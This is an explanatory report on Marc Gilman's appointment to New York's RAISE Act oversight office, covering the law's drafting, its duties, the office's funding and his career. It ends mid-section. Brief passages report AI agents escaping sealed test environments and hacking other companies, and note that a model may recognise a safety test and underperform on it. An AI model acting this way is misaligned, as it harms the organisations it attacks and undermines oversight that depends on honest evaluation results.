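# Marc Gilman's Appointment to New York's AI Oversight Office

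## The September 2026 announcement and the law behind it

On 21 September 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul named Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer, deputy director for the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The act is New York's law on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence models, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) will carry out the law. DIGIT is a new office within the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates banks and insurers, and Gilman is its first full-time hire.

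Hochul announced the appointment at a news conference in Manhattan. Gilman joined her, along with Attorney General Letitia James and the act's two sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes of Brooklyn and Assembly Member Alex Bores of Manhattan (Nicholas Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Newsday, 2026). James was there because her office can sue developers that break the law. According to the news site Infobae, she warned that her office would hold big technology companies to account if they ignored the act.

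Apart from the appointment, the main news was a date. The state would begin directing large AI developers to register in November, ahead of the law's start in January. A staff report on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, *New York plans November registration push for large AI developers* (2026), is useful for what it found missing. Hochul put forward no specific new bill or rule, gave no figure for what companies would owe the state, and did not identify the companies that would have to register. She did say that she would look for ways to build on the act in the coming months, and that the state could examine safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". (By early November, StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) was describing a proposed successor with independent audits.)

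The announcement followed several cases in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Earlier in September, executives of several major AI companies had called for an industry-wide slowdown. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 had provided for a task force to challenge state AI laws, and at the news conference Hochul called his approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

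### How the act became law

The law that Gilman has to carry out differs substantially from the bill that New York's legislators first passed, so readers who rely on older articles about the act can get its provisions wrong.

Gounardes and Bores got their bill through the legislature on 12 June 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). They aimed it at the biggest developers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as examples in *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers*. Each developer would have had to write a safety plan against disasters that could kill or injure 100 or more people or do more than $1 billion in damage. According to the payments news outlet PYMNTS, the bill would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, and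 required them to disclose safety incidents within 72 hours.

Hochul did not sign the bill for six months, and California enacted its law first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. In a New York State Senate release of 29 September, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025), Gounardes and Bores called the California law groundbreaking and cited it as a reason for New York to act too.

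In December, Hochul sent the sponsors a copy of their bill with the original text crossed out and replaced by a nearly word-for-word match of California's SB 53, according to people who had seen the document and were cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Talks stalled at first because the governor treated this as her best offer. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the final law used California's as its base and added a handful of changes to strengthen it. Technology lobbyists had pressed for the California wording, arguing that companies need uniform rules across states. The sponsors won back tougher requirements on reporting incidents, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

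Hochul signed the June text of the act on 19 December 2025. New York governors cannot rewrite a bill that has reached their desk, so they usually sign it on the understanding that the legislature will then pass the agreed changes as a separate law, called a chapter amendment. Hochul attached a memorandum with her reasons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's client note, quotes her complaint that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity".

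So for three months there were effectively two versions of the RAISE Act, one signed and one promised, and descriptions from that winter mix them. The sponsors' release on the day of signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), describes the oversight office in DFS, which only the amendment added. The law firm Jones Walker described the new office alongside definitions that were soon removed. It also listed a ban on retaliation against employees who report dangers, which the final act does not contain.

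Legislators introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the legal site Mondaq republished. The act would originally have taken effect ninety days after it became law, in March 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 1 January 2027.

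### What the amendment changed

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Hochul signed in March, repeals the entire earlier article and replaces it with a new one.

The most important provision removed from the June bill is the ban on risky deployment, which would have let the state argue that a particular model was too dangerous to release. The amended act requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. If the company's own framework permits a release, nothing else in the act forbids it on safety grounds. This is the best evidence for Route Fifty's description of the law as "watered down".

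Other changes strengthened the law or made it neither clearly weaker nor clearly stronger. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 people killed or injured to just over 50, which widens the law. The test for who counts as a big developer also changed. Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act*, a law firm's summary of the earlier version, gives a threshold of 10^26 computing operations together with $100 million in computing costs. The amended act keeps the operations threshold, drops the cost threshold, and uses company revenue to determine which developers have the heaviest duties. Incident reports, which the June bill sent to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, now go to the office in DFS.

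Much of the new text comes from California's SB 53. Wiley notes that the computing and revenue thresholds are the same, and that New York adopted SB 53's language on safety frameworks and on transparency reports, the shorter documents that developers publish with each new model. The definition of catastrophic risk also matches, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so a large developer that has complied should already have most of the documents that New York requires it to publish on its website.

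The laws differ mostly in developers' direct obligations to the state. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York gives them 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* identifies this gap as a complication for companies working in both states. California assigned oversight to its existing Office of Emergency Services. New York created a dedicated office, made large developers pay for it, and gave it the power to write rules, which can include reporting and publication requirements beyond those in the act.

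The act does not use the name DIGIT and refers only to "an office" within DFS that reports to the superintendent. The name comes from Hochul's State of the State address of 13 January 2026, in which she proposed a body for digital safety in general, with AI models as one part of its work (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026).

Judging by the text alone, the sponsors gave up a rule about dangerous models and got a regulator. Whether that was a defeat depends on the regulator. A ban on unreasonable risk would have bound developers and given the attorney general grounds to sue, even if no state agency had hired anyone. A duty to publish a framework and follow it achieves much less unless someone competent reads the framework and checks that developers comply, which is why the staffing of a small office in a financial regulator matters.

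### Whom the act covers

The definitions come in layers, and each later one depends on the ones before it.

The law's definitions build on the term *foundation model*, which means an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The large language models behind popular chatbots clearly qualify, but a system built only to read X-rays does not.

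A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) integer or floating-point operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A single high-end AI chip can reach a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second. At that speed, it would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips would need just under four months. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

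The threshold depends on the computing used to train a model, so a developer that found a way to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the computing would fall outside the act, however dangerous the model was. Counting operations lets a developer work out before training begins whether a model will cross the threshold, which it couldn't do with a test of the finished model's abilities.

A *frontier developer* is a person, including a company or other non-governmental organisation, that has trained a frontier model or has started training one and intends to use that much computing. A company can therefore come under the act before it has a finished model or a product. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out that buying an AI application does not by itself make a business a developer, though fine-tuning someone else's model requires closer analysis.

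A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large. An independent start-up with $400 million in revenue does not, however large its model, and most of the duties don't apply to it until the year after its revenue exceeds $500 million.

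The act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A company headquartered in San Francisco can therefore fall under the act. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research on AI models, and so is Empire AI, the state's research computing consortium.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

*Catastrophic risk* is the idea on which most of the duties rest, and its definition is narrower than the phrase suggests. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will contribute in a material way to a disaster of a certain size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model has to be doing one of these things:

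- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, where the conduct is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Wiley's summary adds a condition to the last of these, that the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The statute uses that phrase in its definition of a critical safety incident, not here.

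The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes cases where the model was used alongside other software and did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as loss of property.

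The act treats a risk as catastrophic only if the harm could come from a single incident. If a model helped a million fraudsters steal $2,000 each in separate incidents, the risk would not qualify, even though the losses would total $2 billion. The definition also limits how the act applies to break-ins like those that preceded Hochul's news conference. A cyberattack by an unsupervised AI agent is the sort of conduct it describes, but the attack legally counts as a catastrophe only if it seriously hurts or kills more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property.

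### What developers have to do

The table lists the main duties that apply from 1 January 2027. A large frontier developer registers with the office by filing a *disclosure statement* and pays a *cost share* toward the office's expenses. The act calls this payment an "assessment", but this report uses "cost share" to avoid confusion with risk assessments.

| Duty | Who owes it | When |
|---|---|---|
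| Publish a transparency report on a new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at deployment |
| Report critical safety incidents to the office | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | At all times |
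| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year |
| Send the office a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from internal use of the developer's own models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
| File a disclosure statement and pay the cost share | Large frontier developers | Current statement required to operate in New York; renewal at least every two years |

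The statute applies the 72-hour rule to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A start-up with $400 million in sales doesn't have to publish a framework or register, but if it loses control of its model and someone is hurt, it must tell the office within three days. News accounts of the September announcement tended to attach all of these duties to large developers. Spangler's report and the one from the radio station WRFA, which follows the governor's office closely, both describe the 72-hour rule that way.

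## Marc Gilman's background and the post he holds

Gilman's full title is Deputy Director for the RAISE Act, so he is not the head of DIGIT. Reports of the announcement differ on how much authority he has. Spangler wrote that Gilman would oversee the law's rollout. WRFA reported that he will "support" the state's implementation, a weaker word that is probably closer to the governor's own wording. *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (Edwards, 2026), an article on the New York news site Hell Gate, calls him "a deputy director", which does not rule out others.

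None of these reports names a director or identifies Gilman's superior. By law the office reports to the DFS superintendent, so Gilman presumably does too, directly or indirectly. The director's post may be vacant, or a DFS official may be filling it alongside other work. Until the state names someone, outsiders can't tell who decides how many engineers the office hires, or who is responsible if it falls behind.

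Gilman's title also covers less than the office does. Large frontier developers are only the office's "first focus", according to *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*, a July 2026 release from the governor's office on EIN Presswire. The release also lists the state's recent laws on children's safety online. If DIGIT takes on such work, it may well need other deputies.

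Hochul convened several state agencies to prepare for the law right after she signed it, and DFS employees with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on it when Gilman arrived. He joined about nine months into the preparations and a little over three months before the law takes effect.

### From litigation to compliance

Gilman has a bachelor's degree from the University of Pennsylvania and a law degree from the London School of Economics, according to Fordham Law's *Marc G. Gilman*. He worked as a litigation associate at the law firm Schiff Hardin and in the legal and compliance departments of the investment bank Morgan Stanley. His title at the bank was executive director, a rank below managing director that many people hold.

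He then became general counsel and vice president of compliance at Theta Lake, a software company in Santa Barbara, California. He was writing for its blog by 2021. Most of his biographies list 15 years of experience in law, finance and technology, but the number is out of date in at least some of them, because Risk Management Magazine's *Marc Gilman* gives it with an article from June 2021 and 1LoD's *Marc Gilman* gives it with a conference keynote from 2025.

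Theta Lake's *Marc Gilman* also lists two professional certificates in privacy law, one for Europe and one for the United States. Gilman teaches part-time at Fordham as an adjunct, with a course on compliance, technology and financial services. It is unclear from the announcement whether he will continue teaching.

The description of the course comes from the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *Marc Gilman*, an undated page that lists him as a junior board member. The project is a New York group that campaigns against government surveillance, while Theta Lake mainly sells software that monitors what employees say to each other and to clients. He has therefore seen monitoring from the perspective of both people who sell it and people who object to it. The two positions are compatible, since a bank has a legal duty to supervise its brokers and a police department has no similar duty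 to watch the public.

### What Theta Lake sells

US brokers have to keep records of their business communications and supervise what their staff tell clients. This was fairly simple when business went through e-mail, but became harder when staff moved to video calls, where an adviser might make a promise aloud, show a chart on a shared screen and send a follow-up in the chat window.

Theta Lake sells software for this problem, mainly to financial firms. In *Marc Gilman*, a profile on the website of SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, Gilman says the software captures video, voice, chat and e-mail, archives what a customer needs to keep, and uses AI to flag possible breaches of regulatory, privacy or security rules. The customer's compliance staff can then review what it flags.

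The company has since extended the product to text that AI writes. RegTech Analyst's *Theta Lake unveils AI governance suite for compliance* describes tools for regulated businesses that use assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Zoom AI Companion. If Copilot drafts an e-mail to a client and leaves out a required disclosure, the software is meant to catch the omission. It can also track the prompts employees type and redact sensitive data, according to Theta Lake.

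Gilman's former employer sells tools for overseeing AI, so it is fair to call it an "AI security company." But the tools check what a finished assistant writes in an office. They don't measure whether the underlying model could help someone make a nerve agent, and a buyer of Copilot wouldn't need that measured.

### The work of a compliance chief

The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's biography of Gilman lists his duties at Theta Lake as advising on technology, privacy, dealings with regulators, audits and product strategy. The audit work has the most in common with his new job.

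One of the standards it names is SOC 2, which customers often ask software suppliers to meet. An outside accountant examines whether a company has the controls it claims to have over customers' data and, in the fuller version, tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. If the company claims that it removes a departing employee's access within a day, the accountant picks some departed employees and asks for the logs. Someone at the company has to make sure the policy is accurate, staff follow it, and the evidence exists when the accountant asks. Advising on that process was part of Gilman's job at Theta Lake. He also lists among his areas PCI DSS, a standard for handling payment card data, and HIPAA, the US law on health information.

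RegTech Analyst's *Theta Lake launches AI governance suite upgrade* reports that the company was also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The report does not describe Gilman's part in the certification, though such work is clearly part of a compliance chief's job.

### His writing on AI and regulation

Gilman's posts on Theta Lake's blog, collected in *Marc Gilman*, are mostly about financial regulators and what they expect of firms. AI comes up several times. In 2021 he described the company's response when US agencies, including the Federal Reserve, requested comment on AI in financial services. The company explained how its product used AI and suggested how the agencies might build a framework for assessing AI risk. It sent a similar response when two British regulators asked for views in late 2022.

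In *Bard of The 21st Century*, Gilman (2023) noted that some financial firms were promoting new uses for generative AI while others were blocking it outright. He recommended evaluating each use carefully and setting rules on what is acceptable. This was sensible advice for a bank in May 2023, but it has little to do with the dangers that the RAISE Act addresses.

Two other posts are more relevant to his new job. In April 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign counterparts published guidance on designing secure software. Gilman saw the guidance as shifting responsibility away from customers and towards the companies that make software. The RAISE Act similarly places responsibility on a model's developer.

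The other post concerns a record-keeping rule of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Since the late 1990s the rule had required brokers to store electronic records in a form that nobody could erase or rewrite. In October 2022 the SEC let them use systems that keep an audit trail instead. Gilman welcomed the change because it did not tie firms to one technology. If he brings that preference to DIGIT, he might favour rules that leave developers free to choose their tests but require them to keep good records of what they did.

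That is a guess based on little evidence. He wrote the post as the lawyer of a company that stood to sell more software under the new SEC rule, and in it he pointed out how well the company's product suited the rule.

NSCP's *Marc Gilman* lists him as a speaker at a closed session for large firms at a 2022 compliance conference. The session covered "off-channel" communications, meaning business that employees conduct on apps their employer doesn't record.

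### Whether a compliance lawyer suits the job

News coverage of the appointment contains no outside opinion on Gilman's suitability. The reactions are about the governor and the law, with Edwards calling the announcement "a significant about-face" for Hochul and a White House official complaining to Spangler about a patchwork of state laws. Any case for or against Gilman therefore has to come from comparing his record with the job's duties.

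His record fits much of the job. Most of the developers' duties involve producing documents and meeting deadlines, and he will be familiar with the 72-hour rule for incidents because the General Data Protection Regulation, the European privacy law in which he specialises, gives companies the same time to tell a regulator about most breaches of personal data. Companies often have to report before they understand what happened, so the regulator has to know which questions to ask next.

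He should also be good at telling how much a developer has promised. A lawyer who has had to defend a company's policies to auditors is likely to notice quickly that "we test every frontier model before release" is a commitment someone can check, while "we test models as appropriate" is hardly a commitment at all.

A compliance lawyer's skills are not enough when the promise is clear and the developer has kept it. A framework might commit a developer to test each new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and to withhold the model if it scores above a stated threshold. A compliance lawyer can confirm that the test took place before release, that the right executive approved the result, and that the published transparency report agrees with it. None of this shows that the test was any good. The testers may have given the model too few attempts, or denied it tools that a real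 attacker would have. The model may have recognised the test and performed below its ability. To spot such faults, the office needs someone who has run these tests or at least knows how they fail.

A large developer writes its own safety framework, so it can comply faithfully with a weak one. The kind of audit Gilman knows from Theta Lake partly avoids this problem, because a professional body of accountants sets the SOC 2 criteria, not the company being audited.

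Gounardes wants to change that. By September he had introduced one bill under which the state would set minimum standards for the frameworks, and another that would require a yearly review by an independent third party. Both were in State Senate committees at the time of the announcement, according to *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」*, a report in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. The first bill would make Gilman's job considerably more technical, since someone would have to decide what counts as an adequate test for biological risk.

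Even under the present law, National Law Review advises developers to involve their model safety, engineering and security teams in the frameworks, as well as their legal staff. Reading the frameworks properly will therefore probably require engineers too.

Gilman does not have to be one of those engineers. He can draw on existing DFS employees, and a new research centre at Binghamton University will help review the frameworks, according to The Paypers. The attorney general has also set up an AI unit with technical expertise, which will lead her office's enforcement of the act, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) explains. But outside experts are a poor substitute for technical staff within Gilman's office, because someone there has to choose what to ask them and recognise a weak answer.

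Gilman's published career history includes no job at OpenAI, Anthropic or another developer of frontier models. He therefore won't be reviewing the work of former colleagues, but he also hasn't seen from the inside how such a company decides that a model is safe enough to release.

On balance, he looks like a reasonable first hire. The office's earliest tasks are to get developers registered and set up a system for their filings, and a compliance lawyer can do both well. The objection becomes serious if the office's next several hires have the same background.

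### Since September

Gilman has kept a low profile since the announcement. DFS has opened the registration portal and issued guidance with quarterly deadlines for the risk summaries. Both are part of the work he joined the state to support, but reports on them don't credit him. The Paypers' account of the portal's launch cites the governor and a spokesperson but doesn't mention him. As of early December 2026, press coverage of the office had not quoted him on how he intends to do the job.

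## Where the office sits, who pays for it and who works there

Gilman's RAISE Act office, DIGIT, is part of DFS, a department that the governor controls. Hochul chooses the superintendent who runs it, and by law DIGIT reports to that superintendent. Kaitlin Asrow became acting superintendent in October 2025. The State Senate had confirmed her predecessor, Adrienne Harris, according to Araullo's *Kaitlin Asrow appointed acting superintendent as Adrienne Harris set to exit*. Hochul could still nominate someone else for the permanent job, in which case DIGIT might change bosses soon after it starts.

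Asrow has more experience with technology than one might expect of a bank regulator. She told legislators at a budget hearing in February that she had led the department's research and innovation division for four years and had been responsible for licensing and supervising virtual currency companies (Asrow, 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*). Before that she worked in the Federal Reserve system, where the risks she dealt with included AI and data privacy.

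### One name for two offices

People use the name DIGIT both for the office that the RAISE Act creates and for a much broader body that Hochul proposed in January 2026. The act gives its office powers over AI developers, while the broader body seems to have none of its own.

The RAISE Act's office registers large frontier developers, receives their reports and can write rules. Hochul can't abolish the office or cancel those tasks without a change in the law.

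On the morning of Hochul's State of the State address, Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) described the broader DIGIT as a regulatory body that would oversee the state's AI rules. According to National Law Review, the subjects DIGIT would coordinate include social media, chatbots, prices set by algorithm and AI-generated performers in advertisements. The announcement gave no details of DIGIT's structure or authority.

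Asrow called DIGIT "a stand-alone office supported by DFS". Her short passage on it is about consumers' safety online and mentions neither the RAISE Act nor frontier models. "Stand-alone" seems to conflict with the act that Hochul signed a month later, which puts the office inside DFS and under the superintendent. Asrow may have meant that DIGIT would be separate from the divisions that supervise banks and insurers.

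Two proposals in this year's budget negotiations would have given the broader DIGIT a firmer basis in law. One was Hochul's plan to regulate data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. Brokers would have had to register with DFS every year and delete a person's data within 45 days of a request. The other was in the New York State Senate's budget proposal, which included a new part to "codify the responsibilities" of DIGIT.

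The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026), dated 27 May, records that the final budget left out the data-broker plan, and the report's list of DFS measures includes nothing that would codify DIGIT's role. Legislators did approve money for an office of that name. The broader DIGIT therefore has a budget line and the governor's backing, but apparently no statute requiring companies to obey it.

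A large frontier developer breaks the law if it refuses DIGIT's request for its quarterly risk summary. But a social media company can decline to tell DIGIT how it protects children's accounts unless another law requires it to answer, and a different agency might be responsible for enforcing that law. The attorney general already enforces several of New York's technology laws, including the one on algorithmic pricing.

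Hochul doesn't need a statute to have DIGIT bring agencies together, advise her or draft bills, but a later governor could also end that work without one.

### Why a bank and insurance regulator

Much of the office's work under the RAISE Act is ordinary for DFS. The department licenses companies, keeps track of who owns them, reads their filings and examines them. It also handles a lot of commercially sensitive information, as the office will when developers send it confidential accounts of what could go wrong with models they use internally.

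The closest match is DFS's cybersecurity regulation for financial companies. Asrow told legislators that the department had finished phasing in amendments to it in November 2025. The regulation requires each company to assess its own risks and base its defences on the results. A safety framework under the RAISE Act works similarly, but addresses catastrophic risk instead of hacking.

On 10 September 2026, eleven days before Hochul introduced Gilman, the department issued guidance on the faults its examiners had been finding in such self-assessments. According to Lowenstein Crypto's *Crypto Brief*, companies had incomplete lists of their systems, used weak or inconsistent methods, and had security controls with little connection to the risks they had identified. DFS now wants companies to link each risk to a specific control or to a documented decision to accept it.

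Someone with that experience could spot gaps in a safety framework. If a developer wrote that it would treat a model as dangerous once it reached a certain level of skill in biology, this reader would look for the measure that takes effect at that level and the person who has to approve it, because the threshold would mean little without both.

But DFS learned about those faults by examining companies. An office that only reads what developers write about themselves could easily miss ways in which a developer's practices differ from its framework.

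An obvious objection to putting the office in DFS is that AI safety lies outside the department's expertise. DFS has worked on AI, but mostly on how financial companies use it. Asrow developed three pieces of guidance in 2024, on AI in insurance underwriting and pricing, on customer service and complaints at virtual currency companies, and on cybersecurity risks. Knowing how to tell whether an algorithm overcharges some drivers is valuable, but it doesn't help an examiner much in judging the tests for dangerous abilities that a safety framework relies on.

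DFS could also neglect the office. The department has to deal with car insurance premiums, health coverage, bank stability and fraud, and millions of New Yorkers notice when those go badly, but most will never notice if a quarterly risk summary goes unread.

The alternatives to DFS were no better. New York had no agency that specialised in frontier models. The June 2025 bill would have sent incident reports to the state's homeland security division, and California chose its emergency office. Both have expertise in disasters, but neither is an obvious place to find people who test AI models.

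DFS has also built a specialist team before. Asrow said that under her leadership the department tripled the headcount of its virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions. That is decent evidence that DFS can staff up for a new technology, but weaker evidence that it can do so for AI, because virtual currency companies hold customers' money and bank examiners already knew a lot about companies that do that.

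DFS was a sensible choice for the registration and filing work. For the scientific work, the choice of department matters less than whether it hires qualified people, which depends partly on funding.

### Where the $10.4 million comes from

The $10.4 million budget covers all of DIGIT, though it is sometimes cited as the budget for implementing the RAISE Act.

In January, Hochul proposed spending $21.2 million to set up DIGIT and hire 32 people, according to the *Yellow Book* (2026), a review of her budget proposal by New York State Assembly Ways and Means Committee staff. The new staff were to study and oversee new technologies, with data brokers and companies that build frontier models given as examples. The final budget cut the amount by $10.8 million, or about half, according to the New York State Senate.

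Legislators more likely halved the office's money because they had taken away one of its two main jobs than because they wanted to spend less on AI safety. The data-broker law would have given DIGIT an entire industry to register and police, and legislators dropped it in the same budget that cut the money. In an earlier proposal, the New York State Senate had accepted Hochul's full figure for running DFS while asking for a stricter data-broker law, so senators don't seem to have set out to shrink the office. However, the budget documents contain no reason for the cut and no breakdown of either sum between AI developers and data brokers.

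The cut also doesn't necessarily mean that the number of posts fell from 32 to 16. The same budget gave the state's cannabis regulator $1.7 million for ten new enforcement staff, or $170,000 each. At that rate, 32 people would cost about $5.4 million, leaving DIGIT roughly $5 million of its $10.4 million for software, outside experts and other costs.

The comparison probably makes DIGIT look better resourced than it is, since engineers who can evaluate frontier models cost more than cannabis inspectors. If the office spent its whole budget on 32 people, it would have $325,000 for each, including benefits and overheads. That is a lot for a state agency, though leading AI companies can pay their researchers far more.

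New York's fiscal year runs from April to March, so the $10.4 million is for the year ending 31 March 2027. The RAISE Act will be in force for only the last three months of that year. Gilman, the first full-time hire, arrived nearly halfway through the year, so DIGIT can't have spent much on its own full-time staff before then. An appropriation is a maximum, so the state can spend less.

This item is about 2 percent of DFS's operating budget for the year, which is a little over $500 million.

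### Who pays, and how to divide the bill

Large frontier developers are supposed to pay shares of the cost of the state's oversight, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). This is normal for DFS, which charges its operating costs to the industries it regulates. Under New York's Financial Services Law, insurers pay in proportion to the premiums they collect in the state. The superintendent decides how to divide the costs among banks, but the division must be just and reasonable.

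It is less clear how much each AI developer will pay. WRFA and EconoTimes both report the duty to pay without giving a formula.

The choice of formula could greatly change how much each developer pays. The table below gives a hypothetical example in which four developers share a $10 million bill under three methods, none of which is DIGIT's announced formula.

| Invented developer | Yearly revenue | Frontier models | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by number of models |
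|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 2 | $2.5 million | $8.33 million | $2 million |
| B | $8 billion | 5 | $2.5 million | $1.33 million | $5 million |
| C | $1.4 billion | 2 | $2.5 million | $0.23 million | $2 million |
| D | $600 million | 1 | $2.5 million | $0.10 million | $1 million |

Equal shares are simple, but they take about 0.4 percent of D's revenue and only 0.005 percent of A's. Dividing by revenue takes the same percentage from each, but A then pays 83 times as much as D, although the office may need just as long to read D's safety framework as A's. Dividing by the number of models matches the workload more closely, but it would give B a reason to argue that its five models are versions of one.

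If companies paid equal shares, a fifth registrant would lower each payment from $2.5 million to $2 million. Under a revenue formula, the saving would depend on the newcomer's size. Companies that register therefore have a financial reason to tell the office about a competitor that hasn't registered.

These amounts would be small for a large developer and are unlikely to drive any company out of New York. Even if a single company with revenue just above the $500 million threshold had to cover DIGIT's entire $10.4 million, it would pay about 2 percent of its revenue.

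Industry funding doesn't make the office financially independent. A New York agency needs an appropriation from the legislature to spend money, even when the money comes from an industry. If legislators appropriated $5 million for DIGIT next year, the office couldn't hire extra staff even if developers had promised to pay $20 million.

The state also had to pay for months of preparation before it had any registered developers to charge, because DFS did not open registration until 10 November 2026. The September announcement left open whether developers will reimburse those costs later.

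### The staff so far

Gilman is the only full-time member of the office whom Spangler and WRFA name. In September the state promised more full-time staff "in the coming weeks and months", but gave no number or job titles. EconoTimes' mid-November report on the opening of the registration portal mentions no further hires at DIGIT. The best public indication of the size Hochul had in mind is still the 32 posts in her January proposal, which were for an office that would also regulate data brokers.

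For now, the office depends on DFS employees who were working on the law before Gilman came. WRFA doesn't report how many there are or whether they do this full-time. Borrowed staff are useful at the start because they know the department's systems and can begin at once, but less so if they also have to examine banks, because a serious AI incident can't wait a week the way a bank examination usually can.

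The Office of Information Technology Services and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services also joined the preparations. The state hasn't said publicly what each agency's role is, but their usual work gives some idea.

The technology office runs computer systems for the rest of the state government. It is much larger than DIGIT, with more than 4,000 posts in Hochul's budget proposal. It would probably help DIGIT most with security. According to Mondaq, the RAISE Act requires DIGIT to set up a confidential way for developers to submit their quarterly risk summaries and to take reasonable precautions against unauthorised access. The summaries would be an attractive target for hackers, including those who work for foreign governments, because they would contain the leading AI companies' private worries about their own models.

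The homeland security division coordinates the state's response to emergencies. DIGIT can read an incident report and ask the developer questions, but it has no ambulances or police, so another agency would have to act if a report described an attack in progress. The act lets DIGIT share reports with other government bodies at its discretion, so the division could still receive some.

### The power to write rules

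DIGIT can issue regulations that require developers to provide information after a critical safety incident, according to Mondaq. For example, the office could require a developer to explain within a few months what caused an incident and what the developer changed as a result. The act itself lets developers amend their first report when they learn more, but doesn't require it.

DIGIT may also accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of some of the act's reporting duties. A developer must notify the office to use this option. If the federal government set up a suitable system for reporting AI incidents, DIGIT could spare companies from reporting the same event twice. That would partly answer the White House's complaint about conflicting state laws.

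The March amendment removed the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and DIGIT probably couldn't use its rulemaking power to restore it. New York's courts don't let agencies use regulations to decide policy questions that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down an indoor smoking ban that a public health council had adopted after legislators repeatedly failed to pass one. A developer could make a similar argument against a rule that restored the ban on risky models. A rule about what developers must report would be much easier to defend.

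A New York agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and allow at least 60 days for comments before adopting it. A proposal published in December therefore couldn't take effect by 1 January through the normal process, though agencies can adopt temporary emergency rules more quickly.

DFS has published only guidance for developers so far, and EconoTimes' account of the portal's opening mentions no proposed regulation. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to correct than regulation, which suits an office that has yet to receive its first quarterly summary. But guidance only explains how the department reads the law. Unlike a valid regulation, it is not binding, so a developer that disagrees can ignore it and argue that the act requires less.

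DFS's recent work on another new law gives a rough idea of how quickly DIGIT might propose rules. In 2025, New York enacted a licensing system for "buy now, pay later" loans, which let shoppers spread a purchase over several payments. DFS introduced detailed regulations in February 2026, according to Asrow. If DIGIT takes about as long after the RAISE Act's final version in March 2026, it would propose its first rules in early 2027, when developers are already sending in their filings.

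## Registering the developers

The office can start registering developers without writing any rules, because the act already lists most of what they have to file. On 10 November 2026 DFS opened the RAISE Portal, a website where large frontier developers submit their disclosure statements. The first statements are due by 1 January 2027.

According to National Law Review, a company sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing has authority to act for it, and submits the information. Its lawyers and finance staff can do nearly all of this without the engineers.

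### What a developer files

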